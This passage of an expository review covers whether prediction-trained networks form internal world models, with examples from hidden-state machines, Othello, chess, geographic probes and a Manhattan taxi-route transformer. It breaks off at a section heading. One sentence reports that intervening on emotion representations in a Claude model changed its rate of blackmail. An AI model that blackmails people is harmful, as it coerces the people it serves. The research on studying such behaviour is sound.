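A hypothetical machine is always in one of two hidden states, A or B. It emits a 1 with probability 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B, and emits a 0 otherwise. After each symbol, it switches to the other state with probability 0.1. An observer knows these rules but sees only the symbols, and at first thinks A and B are equally likely. The probability that the machine starts in A and emits a 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability that it starts in B and emits a 1 is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. So if the first symbol is a 1, the probability that the machine was in A when it emitted the 1 is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.818.

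The machine may then have switched states, so the probability that it is in A for the next symbol is 0.818 × 0.9 + 0.182 × 0.1, or about 0.755. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is therefore 0.755 × 0.9 + 0.245 × 0.2, or about 0.728. The table shows the same calculation for some other sequences.

| Symbols so far | Belief in A after the last symbol | Belief in A after the possible switch | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
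|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.755 | 0.728 |
| 1, then 0 | 0.278 | 0.322 | 0.425 |
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.189 | 0.332 |
| 0, then 1 | 0.512 | 0.509 | 0.557 |

The order of the symbols matters, because an observer who only counted them would treat "1, then 0" and "0, then 1" alike and predict badly after either. Even after a very long run of 1s, the belief never rises above about 0.875, because the machine may have switched since the last symbol.

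In general, the update after a symbol x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η lists the current probabilities, and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds, for each pair of states, the probability of emitting x and moving from the first to the second. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the results, and dividing by this sum makes the new probabilities total 1. For the symbol 1, the matrix has the rows (0.81, 0.09) and (0.02, 0.18). Starting from (0.5, 0.5), the product is (0.415, 0.135), and dividing by the sum of 0.55 gives (0.755, 0.245), as before.

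A network that predicts such a machine well needs the machine's rules in its weights and the current belief in its activations. In this example, a network that outputs the right probabilities must also encode the belief, since the probability of a 1 is always 0.2 + 0.7 × the belief in A. For other sources, the forecast for the next symbol doesn't determine the belief. Consider a source that repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random bit comes next. One who sees "10" can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the start of a new cycle. Both should give a probability of one half that the next symbol is a 1. But after "01" the symbol after next is certainly a 0, while after "10" it is a 1 three times in four. A predictor that didn't retain which pair it had seen could still predict the next symbol equally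 well, but it would predict the one after that less accurately.

### Looking for belief states in transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of machines like these, only to predict the next token. They calculated the correct belief state for each input, then fitted a linear function from the network's activations to these belief states.

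One machine had three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief about its current state is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state, and the possible beliefs together form a fractal. A linear function of the 64 activations in the last layer reproduced this fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, so the points were typically off by about 0.02. The fit was about as good on inputs that the researchers held back. When they shuffled the pairing of inputs and beliefs, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, which shows that the method doesn't produce a fractal from just any set of activations.

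For this machine, however, different beliefs also gave different forecasts of the next token. A second machine provides stronger evidence. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ. An observer can be in 36 different belief states, many of which imply the same next-token forecast. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these states. Distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in those measurements (R² = 0.95), whereas distances between the next-token forecasts accounted for only 31 per cent. The network represented distinctions that mattered only for later tokens. These distinctions appeared in the activations of all layers taken together, but not in any single layer.

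The experiments used at most five hidden states and three symbols, and they did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by anything like the formula above. A network can also predict well without representing beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the second task perfectly, although its belief states are not linearly readable. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, looked midway through networks trained on the three-state machine and found a different fractal, which did not match the correct beliefs. The match appeared only later in the computation.

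Text is much harder to test, because nobody can write down its hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a known one. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The direction in use was the hidden state, which lasted about 20 tokens on average before changing to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new network of 110 million weights on these documents alone. A linear probe on this network recovered the belief of an ideal observer, who knew everything about how the text was made, with an R² of 0.49. The probe picked the right state 57.7 per cent of the time, against 76.2 per cent for the ideal observer.

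Most of this success seems to come from recognising the traces each direction leaves in the words. A comparison network, trained on documents in which the state could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test. The first network's advantage disappeared in the part of each document before the first change of state, where knowing the ring does not help. So the first network had probably learned something about which state follows which, but the effect is small.

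Poker offers a more familiar kind of hidden state. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a network the size of the 2019 language model GPT-2 on written records of over two million simulated six-player hands. A linear probe read the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, with about 80 per cent accuracy, and a more flexible two-layer probe reached about 98 per cent. Those figures are weak evidence of beliefs about hidden state, because the rank follows from cards that appear in the record, and a flexible probe can do part of that computation itself.

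The more relevant test concerned a player's chance of winning when the other players' cards are hidden. The flexible probe's estimates correlated at 0.59 with the chances that Kamel and colleagues calculated by simulation, accounting for about 35 per cent of the variation. A full belief state would give a probability to every combination of hidden cards, and the chance of winning is a single number that one could derive from it. The network evidently holds some information about how good a hand is likely to be, but the match is far too loose to show that it holds the correct belief.

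### What optimal prediction forces

The theory behind these experiments specifies exactly how much a perfect predictor must remember about the past. In *Computational Mechanics* (2001), Shalizi and Crutchfield group pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future, as Baltieri and colleagues do for joint models, and call the groups causal states. A predictor that remembers only which group the past belongs to can still predict as well as possible. It may divide the groups further, but *What Is a Macrostate?* explains that it can't merge any of them without predicting worse. A real network predicts imperfectly, so it may merge pasts whose futures differ only slightly or rarely.

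The whole past also suffices for perfect prediction, as Shalizi and Crutchfield note, though it is a lot to store. The tic-tac-toe table does this by putting every sequence of moves in its own group. A transformer can also look back at earlier text, so it could drop a distinction at one token and recover it at a later one, which a recurrent network cannot do. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory applies directly to recurrent networks and that its implications for transformers are much less obvious.

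*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares the two designs. A walker takes 20 steps on a grid, choosing its path at random from all those that end on a required square. Suppose the walker must end where it started, and after eight steps it is four squares to the right of that point. Its next step is left with probability 4/9, right with probability 1/9, and up or down with probability 2/9 each. The probabilities for the rest of the walk depend only on the walker's position and the number of steps left. In one version, obstacles made the next step equally predictable from three different squares, although the later steps differed.

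The researchers trained transformers with one or two layers on the first eight steps of such walks, and the networks predicted the next step about as well as possible. Partway through each network, three numbers accounted for 86 to 99 per cent of the variation in the activations: the average sideways step, the average vertical step and the logarithm of the number of steps taken. The networks computed the averages by giving every earlier step about equal weight. They also distinguished the three squares, although predicting the next step did not require it. The 60 recurrent networks predicted equally well, and the researchers could recover position and time from their activations too, but these were mixed with a lot of other information. The walker's position follows exactly from its steps, so the study involves no real uncertainty about the present. The researchers also did not test the networks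 on walks unlike those in training.

To predict optimally, a system must therefore preserve, somewhere in its text and activations, the distinctions that affect future data, but it need not describe them in a way a person would recognise. Even the tidy transformers in the grid study stored an average step, which has to be multiplied by the number of steps to get a position.

Accurate prediction also doesn't require the system to find the true mechanism when several would produce the same data. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden machines can generate any one stream of symbols with the same probabilities. In the example with A and B, one could replace A with two states that behave identically, and the change would never be detectable from the symbols. The mechanisms can also differ in ways that matter. One source might toss a coin for each symbol, while another reads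 from a list of tosses made last year. If someone swapped the coin for a weighted one, only the first source would change, but a system that only predicts the symbols cannot tell which source it has. Theorems about goal-directed agents can support stronger conclusions because they start from successful action.

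## How to show that a network contains and uses a model

Since a network can predict well with or without a model of the source, researchers have to examine its activations. They mainly use probes, which read the activations, and interventions, which edit them, though both methods can give misleading results.

### Probing

Take a network that reads a lift's event log and predicts the next entry. To probe it for the lift's position, a researcher runs it on several thousand recorded rides, saves its activations after each entry, and notes which storey the lift was really on. The researcher then fits a function that turns the activations into a probability for each storey:

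P = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the list of activations, W is a table of numbers fitted to the examples, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on new rides. If it nearly always gives the right storey, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the lift's position.

A flexible probe can score well by learning part of the task itself, as it may have done with the poker hands. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect on ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 and trained the same probes to predict those labels. ELMo could not have represented the random labels, so a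 probe could succeed only by memorising which label went with which word. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two scores the probe's selectivity.

| Probe | Part of speech (% right) | Random labels (% right) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and far more on the meaningless one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still recommends comparing probe scores with scores on a control task like this.

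Newer controls test for particular shortcuts that a probe could take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would help it solve a task directly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. To check for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, beat their controls.

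The input can also give the answer away. If every entry in the log included the storey, a network that merely passed its input along would do well. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reads each probe score against a lower mark, the best score that some chosen simple inputs allow, and an upper mark, the best that the full input allows:

share recovered = (probe score − lower mark) / (upper mark − lower mark)

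Garg tried this on a network that combines the results of several studies and has to infer how much their true effects differ. On data unlike the training data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information to represent, not because the representation had deteriorated. The upper mark fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the lower mark rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 82 per cent of the gap between them, compared with 78 per cent before the change. Garg also revisited four influential claims about language models, concerning geography, Othello boards, truth and the demographics of users. Some held up against a lower mark computed from the text, but the text itself largely explained others.

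### Intervention

Even a sound probe may find information that the network does not use, as the word-grid experiments suggested. To test for use, a researcher edits the activations. With a linear probe, the simplest edit is

x′ = x + αp

where p is the direction that the probe associates with, say, the fifth storey, and α sets the size of the push. The log stays the same. If the network uses the representation, its predictions should now suit a lift on the fifth storey. It is not enough for the predictions to change, since damaging a network also changes its output.

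A failed edit can also mislead, because later layers may recompute the original value from information the edit missed. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, saw this when they edited the board position inside a network trained on the game Othello. In one case, the next layer restored a disc they had just flipped. They got the best results by repeating the edit through five layers.

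### The network, the world and a simplified image

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg turned these tests into a definition. They illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner controlled by a network that turns camera images into motor commands.

```
camera image  ----->  activations  ----->  motor commands
     ^                     |                      |
     | camera              | probe                | motors
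     |                     v                      v
living room   ----->  floor plan   ----->  robot's movement
```

The top row is the network's actual computation. The bottom row describes it more simply, using a floor plan marked with the robot's position. Two routes lead from the living room to the floor plan. In the first, a person draws the plan directly. In the second, the camera takes a picture, the first part of the network processes it, and a probe reads the plan from the activations. If both routes give the same plan, the activations contain a world model. Under this definition, a world model is a state representation that does not have to predict the results of actions.

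Both the probe and the step from the world to the model must be simple, or almost anything would count as containing a model. The probe is often a linear function. The step from the world to the model is often impossible to write down, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest allowing any simplification that a person can easily describe. They then add further conditions.

A world model is "learned" if no function as simple as the probe could extract it directly from the input. Suppose the camera hangs from the ceiling and the robot is the only bright spot in a dark room. Multiplying each pixel's brightness by its column number and adding the results gives the robot's left-to-right position, so a linear probe could find it in the raw image. If the camera were mounted on the robot and facing a sofa, no such sum would work, and the network would have to compute the position.

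The model is "emergent" if no equally simple function could get it from the output. Finding the robot's position in its activations would be unsurprising if engineers had trained it to report its position, but more interesting if they had trained it only to set its wheel speeds. "Emergent" here does not mean that the model appeared suddenly during training.

A model is "causal" if the right-hand side of the diagram also holds, meaning that the floor plan predicts what the robot does. If someone edits the activations so that the floor plan places the robot beside a wall, the robot should turn away. The model is causally complete if it determines the network's entire output, but more often it determines only one aspect, such as whether the robot turns.

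Finally, a "local" model works only in some situations. The robot might have an accurate plan of the living room but no comparable plan of the garden. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that no one will find more than local models in general-purpose systems.

### When raw observations already contain the state

The "learned" condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a short series of observations can contain the whole state. Consider a child's swing moving through small angles without friction. Its state consists of its angle and its velocity, but a sensor records only the angle, x, at intervals of length d. If ω is the swing's angular frequency, then

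velocity now = ω (x_now cos ωd − x_previous) / sin ωd

Since ω and d are constant, the velocity is a weighted sum of the last two readings. A linear probe would find the velocity in the raw readings, so finding it in a network trained to predict the next angle would reveal very little about the network.

Floris Takens published a general theorem of this kind in 1980. Suppose a system's state consists of n numbers and changes by a fixed smooth rule, and an observer records one number at each step. Apart from exceptional cases, 2n + 1 successive readings determine the state, and the set of all such sequences of readings is a smoothly distorted copy of the set of states. For the swing, n is 2, so by the theorem five readings are enough, although two also work. One exceptional case is a sensor that takes readings exactly half a cycle apart. Each reading is then the negative of the one before,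 so the velocity remains unknown.

The copy in the raw observations may be too distorted for a linear function to decode, in which case a network that makes it linearly decodable has done some computation. To test this, researchers can train the same probe on a window of raw observations and compare its score with that of the probe trained on the network's activations.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) describe an early case in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, which is roughly one character. One of its 4,096 units turned out to track whether a review was favourable. A threshold on that unit alone classified film reviews with 92.30 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier using every unit. The network generated favourable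 reviews when the researchers held the unit at 1 and unfavourable ones when they held it at −1, though some of the unfavourable reviews contained favourable sentences.

In the diagram, the world is the reviewers and their feelings, and the model is a single number. The model is causal, but it is incomplete because a reviewer's mood does not determine the next letter. Whether it counts as learned depends on whether it is compared with single bytes or with short runs of words. No single byte reveals the mood, but a conventional classifier based on short runs of words scored 91.87 per cent on the same film reviews. The mood was therefore fairly easy to extract from the text, although the network received only bytes and had to learn to combine them.

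### Othello

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorisation cannot explain this, because a second network, trained without games that opened with C5, had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

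Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent on the untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the usual worry that such a flexible probe may have computed the board itself, but the difference between the two networks shows that training had evidently made the board much easier to recover.

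Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed the worry by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The probes were right on up to 99.6 per cent of squares, compared with 61.8 per cent for guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game. Colour had been hard to read because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so recovering it requires combining a disc's owner with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do.

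To test whether the network used this board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed one square in the activations and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They counted as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. The average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues did about as well by simply adding the "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer.

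The board model is therefore causal. Ownership of the discs also meets the "learned" condition, since it is not a linear function of the moves, but whether a square is empty does not, since a linear function can compute that from the list of squares played. The model also looks emergent, since different boards can allow the same legal moves.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the exercise with seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven learned the board layout, and they found very similar features across the models. The original result is therefore unlikely to have been a quirk of one network.

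### Chess

Random games are unusual data, and the early Othello methods had worked poorly on a network trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human dataset had been too small. He trained transformers of 25 and 50 million weights on 16 million human chess games, written out character by character. Of the larger one's moves, 99.8 per cent were legal. In a sample of 100 games it played, each differed from every training game by the tenth turn.

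Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6 per cent of squares, against 74.7 per cent on an untrained network. Karvonen then erased from the activations a piece that the network was about to move. This edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5 to 92.0 per cent. Before the edit, the illegal moves were mostly attempts to move the missing piece. The edit had side effects, and in one example it made the network's representation of other pawns less distinct.

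The network had also learned something about the players' skill. A linear probe could tell games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent on an untrained network. Adding a "high skill" direction to the activations raised the larger network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish only from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent, while subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9 per cent. When games began with 20 random moves, adding the direction raised the win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. Karvonen suggests that the network treats random openings as a sign of weak players and predicts weak moves to match. If so, its usual play understates its ability, because it was trained to predict people's moves rather than to win.

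### Maps and dates in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether Llama-2 represents where places are in the world. They gave the model the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes on its activations to predict latitude and longitude. For the largest version, with 70 billion weights, the probes reached an R² of 0.91 on places they had not been trained on. Probes for the year in which historical figures died reached 0.84, but probes for locations within New York City reached only 0.36.

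A probe could draw such a map even if the model represented only which country each place is in, because the probe could learn the position of each country's centre from its training examples and put every town there. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore withheld whole countries from the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Chance is 0.5. Withholding countries raised this error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right place, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence for a map.

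Li, Viégas and Wattenberg pointed out that nobody had shown these maps to be learned, because counts of which words occur together already contain rough geographic information. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on its neighbours in a large body of text. The average vector of the words in a name predicted a place's coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and a person's year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Llama-2 did considerably better, but mostly by putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Every method ordered items poorly within a country or century. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish between people with the same name, matched the smallest Llama-2 on year of death.

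*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves that, in simple word-vector models, regularities in how words occur together can produce circles for the months, curves for historical dates and curved sheets for places. Linear probes can easily read coordinates from these shapes, and the same shapes appear in large language models.

A place name such as "Caspian Sea" contains no coordinates, so the model must have learned the location information in training. The comparison with word vectors does not settle whether it learned a map or a rich set of associations from which a probe can make one. Evidence that the model uses this information is also limited. Gurnee and Tegmark changed the decade that Llama-2 predicted for a song, a film and a book by fixing the value of a single neuron. A stronger test would edit the activations to place a city on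 another continent, then check whether the model's answers about its climate, time zone and neighbours all changed to match.

Barenholtz applied the same comparison to newer and larger models. Sofroniew and colleagues had decoded the emotions of story characters from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Tagliabue and colleagues had found a direction for pain in 25 open models. Barenholtz found that static word vectors could also distinguish sentences about pain from similar ones and identify twelve emotions in stories that never named them, so the decoding results are weaker evidence than they seemed. Both teams had also reported that intervening on these representations changed the models' behaviour, including the rate of blackmail in one case. Word vectors computed outside the model cannot explain those changes, so the interventions are still evidence for a causal representation.

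| Representation | Learned | Emergent | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | Partly; word counts do nearly as well | Probably | Yes, for tone |
| Othello board | Yes for ownership, no for empty squares | Probably | Yes |
| Chess board | Yes | Probably | Yes, with side effects |
| Chess players' skill | Probably | Probably | Yes, for strength of play |
| Places and dates | Disputed | Not shown | Only for single neurons |

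### A model or a bag of heuristics?

Another objection to the Othello result is about how the network computes the board, not whether the board is there. In 2024 researchers traced what individual neurons do and found many narrow rules tied to particular squares. One neuron activates when A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who moved. The rule doesn't carry over to other parts of the board. It is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make some move legal, and neurons in just three layers detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to how far the game had gone. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses many independent heuristics, although they could not rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm.

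The heuristics and the board model are compatible, because most of these rules either update the board or use it to choose moves. Under the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, the computation only has to pass through the board, however the network fills it in. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) searches the same network for such rules and still describes the network as updating a board, then using it to predict legal moves. An eight-layer transformer has too few layers to use the tidier method of updating the board after each of up to 60 moves.

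Nanda and colleagues found signs that the network also has shortcuts that bypass the full board. From about the middle of the game, it often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board was first correct. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so cruder rules may be enough. Yet editing the network's representation of the board in these positions still worked, reducing the average error from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use both the board and shortcuts. Some game-playing networks also do more than match patterns in the current position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network in the chess program Leela represents future moves, and that in some positions these representations are crucial to its choice.

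The objection matters most for positions unlike those in training. The edits to unreachable boards suggest that the step from board to legal moves still works outside ordinary play, at least when one square is changed. They do not test the step from moves to board, where a rule about A4, B4 and C4 does not apply to lines of discs elsewhere. A network can therefore have and use a board model but lack a general rule for how discs flip.

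## A faithful map and unreliable navigation: the Manhattan taxi network

In the Othello experiments, researchers found a representation of the board inside a network that almost never made an illegal move. A network trained on taxi routes through Manhattan gave good directions but seemed to lack an accurate map, because its mistakes implied a street layout that could not exist. Two years later, other researchers examined its activations and found an accurate map, though they did not find one in two other networks from the original study.

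### Three networks that gave good directions

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used records of real taxi rides. They matched each pickup and drop-off to the nearest of 4,580 intersections, connected by 9,846 stretches of street. They wrote each ride as an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions such as N, NE or W, and an end marker. The networks received only these sequences, not a map.

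Vafa and colleagues made three training sets. In the first, every taxi took the shortest route. In the second, the researchers lengthened streets by random amounts, as traffic might, and recalculated the shortest routes. In the third, taxis wandered at random. The random-walk set was the largest, with 91 million routes against 2.9 million for shortest paths. The researchers trained transformers on each set and kept the best one for each. The best model had 89 million weights for shortest paths and 1.5 billion for each of the other two sets.

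All three networks were excellent by the usual measures. They produced valid routes 96 to 99 per cent of the time for pairs of origin and destination that were not in the training data, and 97 per cent of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible. The turn to which they assigned the highest probability was nearly always legal. A linear probe could also identify the taxi's current intersection from their activations more than 90 per cent of the time.

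### Testing more than the next turn

A network that predicted exactly the legal turns after every possible route would have recovered the whole map. Vafa and colleagues prove this, but they also show that a network can predict legal turns nearly perfectly without having a nearly correct map. Their example is a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, in which players drop discs until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that always gives each column a probability of one seventh will make a legal next move more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns are rarely full. The program does this without keeping any record of the board.

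If a taxi can go north or east from each of two street corners, a test of the next turn treats them as the same place. A longer route might reveal a difference, because "north, north, west" could be possible from one corner but run into a building from the other.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about finite automata, makes this precise. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In the smallest automaton that accepts a given set of sequences, any two different states can be told apart by at least one continuation, possibly a long one, that is allowed from one state but not the other. Two sequences that lead to the same state have exactly the same allowed continuations. Causal states use the same idea, but compare the probabilities of continuations instead of whether they are allowed. For the taxi, a state is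 the current intersection and the destination.

Vafa and colleagues turned the theorem into two tests. The compression test uses two routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination. The network generates 30 continuations of one route, and the pair passes only if the network also gives every step of every continuation a probability above 1 per cent after the other route. The distinction test uses two different states and compares the continuations that separate them on the real map with those that separate them for the network. In a third, practical test, the researchers replaced the network's choice with another legal turn, with a fixed probability at each turn, as a road closure might, and checked whether the taxi still arrived.

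| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction (true differences found) | Valid rides, no detours | Valid rides, 10% random detours | Valid rides, 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | about 100% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The random-walk network did much better than the others, but it failed the compression test half the time. It scored 100 per cent on the same test when the researchers compared only single next turns. When they added a 75 per cent chance at each step of forcing the network to take the legal turn it rated least likely, only 51 per cent of its rides were valid.

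Finally, the researchers drew the map that each network's routes implied. They had each network generate 6,400 rides and kept every real street that a ride used. When a ride took a turn that did not exist, they added the imaginary street that best fit the turns that followed. The random-walk network's map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To check whether a few careless errors could explain these false streets, the researchers took correct routes and changed turns at random at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

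Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". In *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), MIT told the public that a model gave near-perfect directions "without having formed an accurate internal map of the city".

However, the control with random errors ruled out only a correct map combined with random errors, so the model could still have had a correct map but tracked the taxi's location on it incorrectly.

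### The map inside the random-walk network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked for the map in the activations of the random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave a direction that serves as a code for that intersection. To read the taxi's position, they found the intersection whose average was nearest to the current activations. On new rides, this method was right at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

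They then tested whether the network used these codes, with an edit they call teleportation. A taxi stands at X, one turn from its destination, and another corner, T, is also one turn from it but in a different direction. The edit is

h′ = h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

where h is the activations and u_T and u_X are the codes for the two corners. The route in the input still leads to X. If the network relies on the code, it should now choose the turn that would be right from T. For 94.0 per cent of the 4,202 intersections that the researchers could test, it did so in more than half of the scenes. In a set of 200 scenes, the edit worked 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when the researchers used the codes of random intersections.

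A map has to record which streets join the intersections as well as the intersections themselves. Beckmann and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each compass direction to predict the code of the intersection that a move in that direction would lead to. At intersections left out of the training, the probes picked the right next intersection, out of more than 4,500, for 89.2 per cent of legal moves, including moves that the taxi did not make. Probes trained on shuffled answers almost never picked the right one.

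The network also tracks the taxi's position as it moves. On rides of about 30 turns, erasing the position codes from earlier steps cut the accuracy of the current position from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. Keeping only the last six codes raised it to 91.7 per cent. Erasing the codes for the turns themselves made almost no difference. The network therefore works out each position from recent ones, instead of adding up all the turns since the start.

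### The goal compass

The position code determines which turns are legal, but the taxi also has to head for its destination. Beckmann and colleagues sorted rides into 16 groups by the bearing of the destination from the taxi and averaged the activations in each group. They used the averages to construct a plane, which they call the goal compass, where the angle gives the bearing with a typical error of 18 degrees.

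When the researchers set the compass to a bearing of their choice, the taxi drove roughly that way for the next 12 turns. When they erased the compass, more than 99 per cent of turns remained legal, but the taxi wandered, and the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 turns away fell from 94 to 23 per cent. Erasing a random plane of the same size had almost no effect.

Because the network learned from random walks, it normally produces indirect routes, which averaged 3.7 times the shortest possible length in one set of rides. Shifting its activations along a single direction cut this average to 1.3 times, so the long routes don't show that the network was unable to take shorter ones.

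### How overlapping codes cause errors

The network has codes for about 4,500 intersections, but most of the variation among them fits into 244 dimensions of its activations. At most 244 directions in that space can be at right angles to each other, so the codes must overlap. Packing more codes into a space than it has dimensions is called superposition. The angle between an intersection's code and the nearest other code averages 48 degrees.

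Overlap means that a signal for one corner is also a weaker signal for others. Let s be the strength of the signal for the true corner and c the overlap between its code and another corner's, which is 1 for identical codes and 0 for codes at right angles. The reading for the other corner is then sc plus some noise, so the wrong corner comes out ahead when

noise > s(1 − c)

With a signal of 360, noise must exceed 126 for a corner with an overlap of 0.65 to be mistaken for the true one, and 223 for a corner with an overlap of 0.38. If the signal weakens to 244, these thresholds fall to 85 and 151. A weak signal therefore makes confusion more likely, including with corners whose codes are less similar to the true one's.

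Signals weaken when a ride becomes unlike the training data. To draw their map, Vafa and colleagues asked for rides between points typically 32 turns apart, whereas the random walks in training typically ended 9 turns from where they began. Some of the requested rides therefore reached 60 turns or more with at least 20 still to go. Such situations make up only 0.1 per cent of those in ordinary rides. In a rerun of the long rides, they made up 5.4 per cent of the situations but accounted for 57 per cent of the illegal turns.

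Illegal turns still affected only 8.5 per cent of the long rides. In about a quarter of these cases, a wrong corner with an overlapping code had the strongest reading. In another quarter, the true corner was still strongest, but other corners together contributed enough to change the choice of turn. In 29 per cent, the signal was weaker still, and an unrelated corner had the strongest reading. In a further 16 per cent, a separate signal for ending the ride had become active while the position code was noisy. Removing the noise from the activations reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the kind of failure.

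### Why similar corners have similar codes

Most confusions do no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar codes. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal turns. For 91 per cent of intersections, the code was closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. If the network confuses two intersections where a taxi can go only north or east, its next turn will still be legal. The codes for recent positions can then correct the error before it matters.

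The grouping also reflects the order in which such a network learns. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller one and tested it during training. After 1,500 training steps, the codes gave the full set of legal turns for 87 per cent of intersections, but the researchers could reliably identify only 9 per cent of intersections from them. After 10,000 steps, the figures were 99 and 71 per cent. The network first learned what kind of corner the taxi was at, which is enough to predict legal turns, and only later which corner it was. The protection against errors may be one reason the grouping persists, although the experiment doesn't establish this. In the taxi network, the grouping coexists with an accurate map, although Vafa's group had criticised such grouping in another study, a 2025 test of inductive bias.

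### Repairing the position

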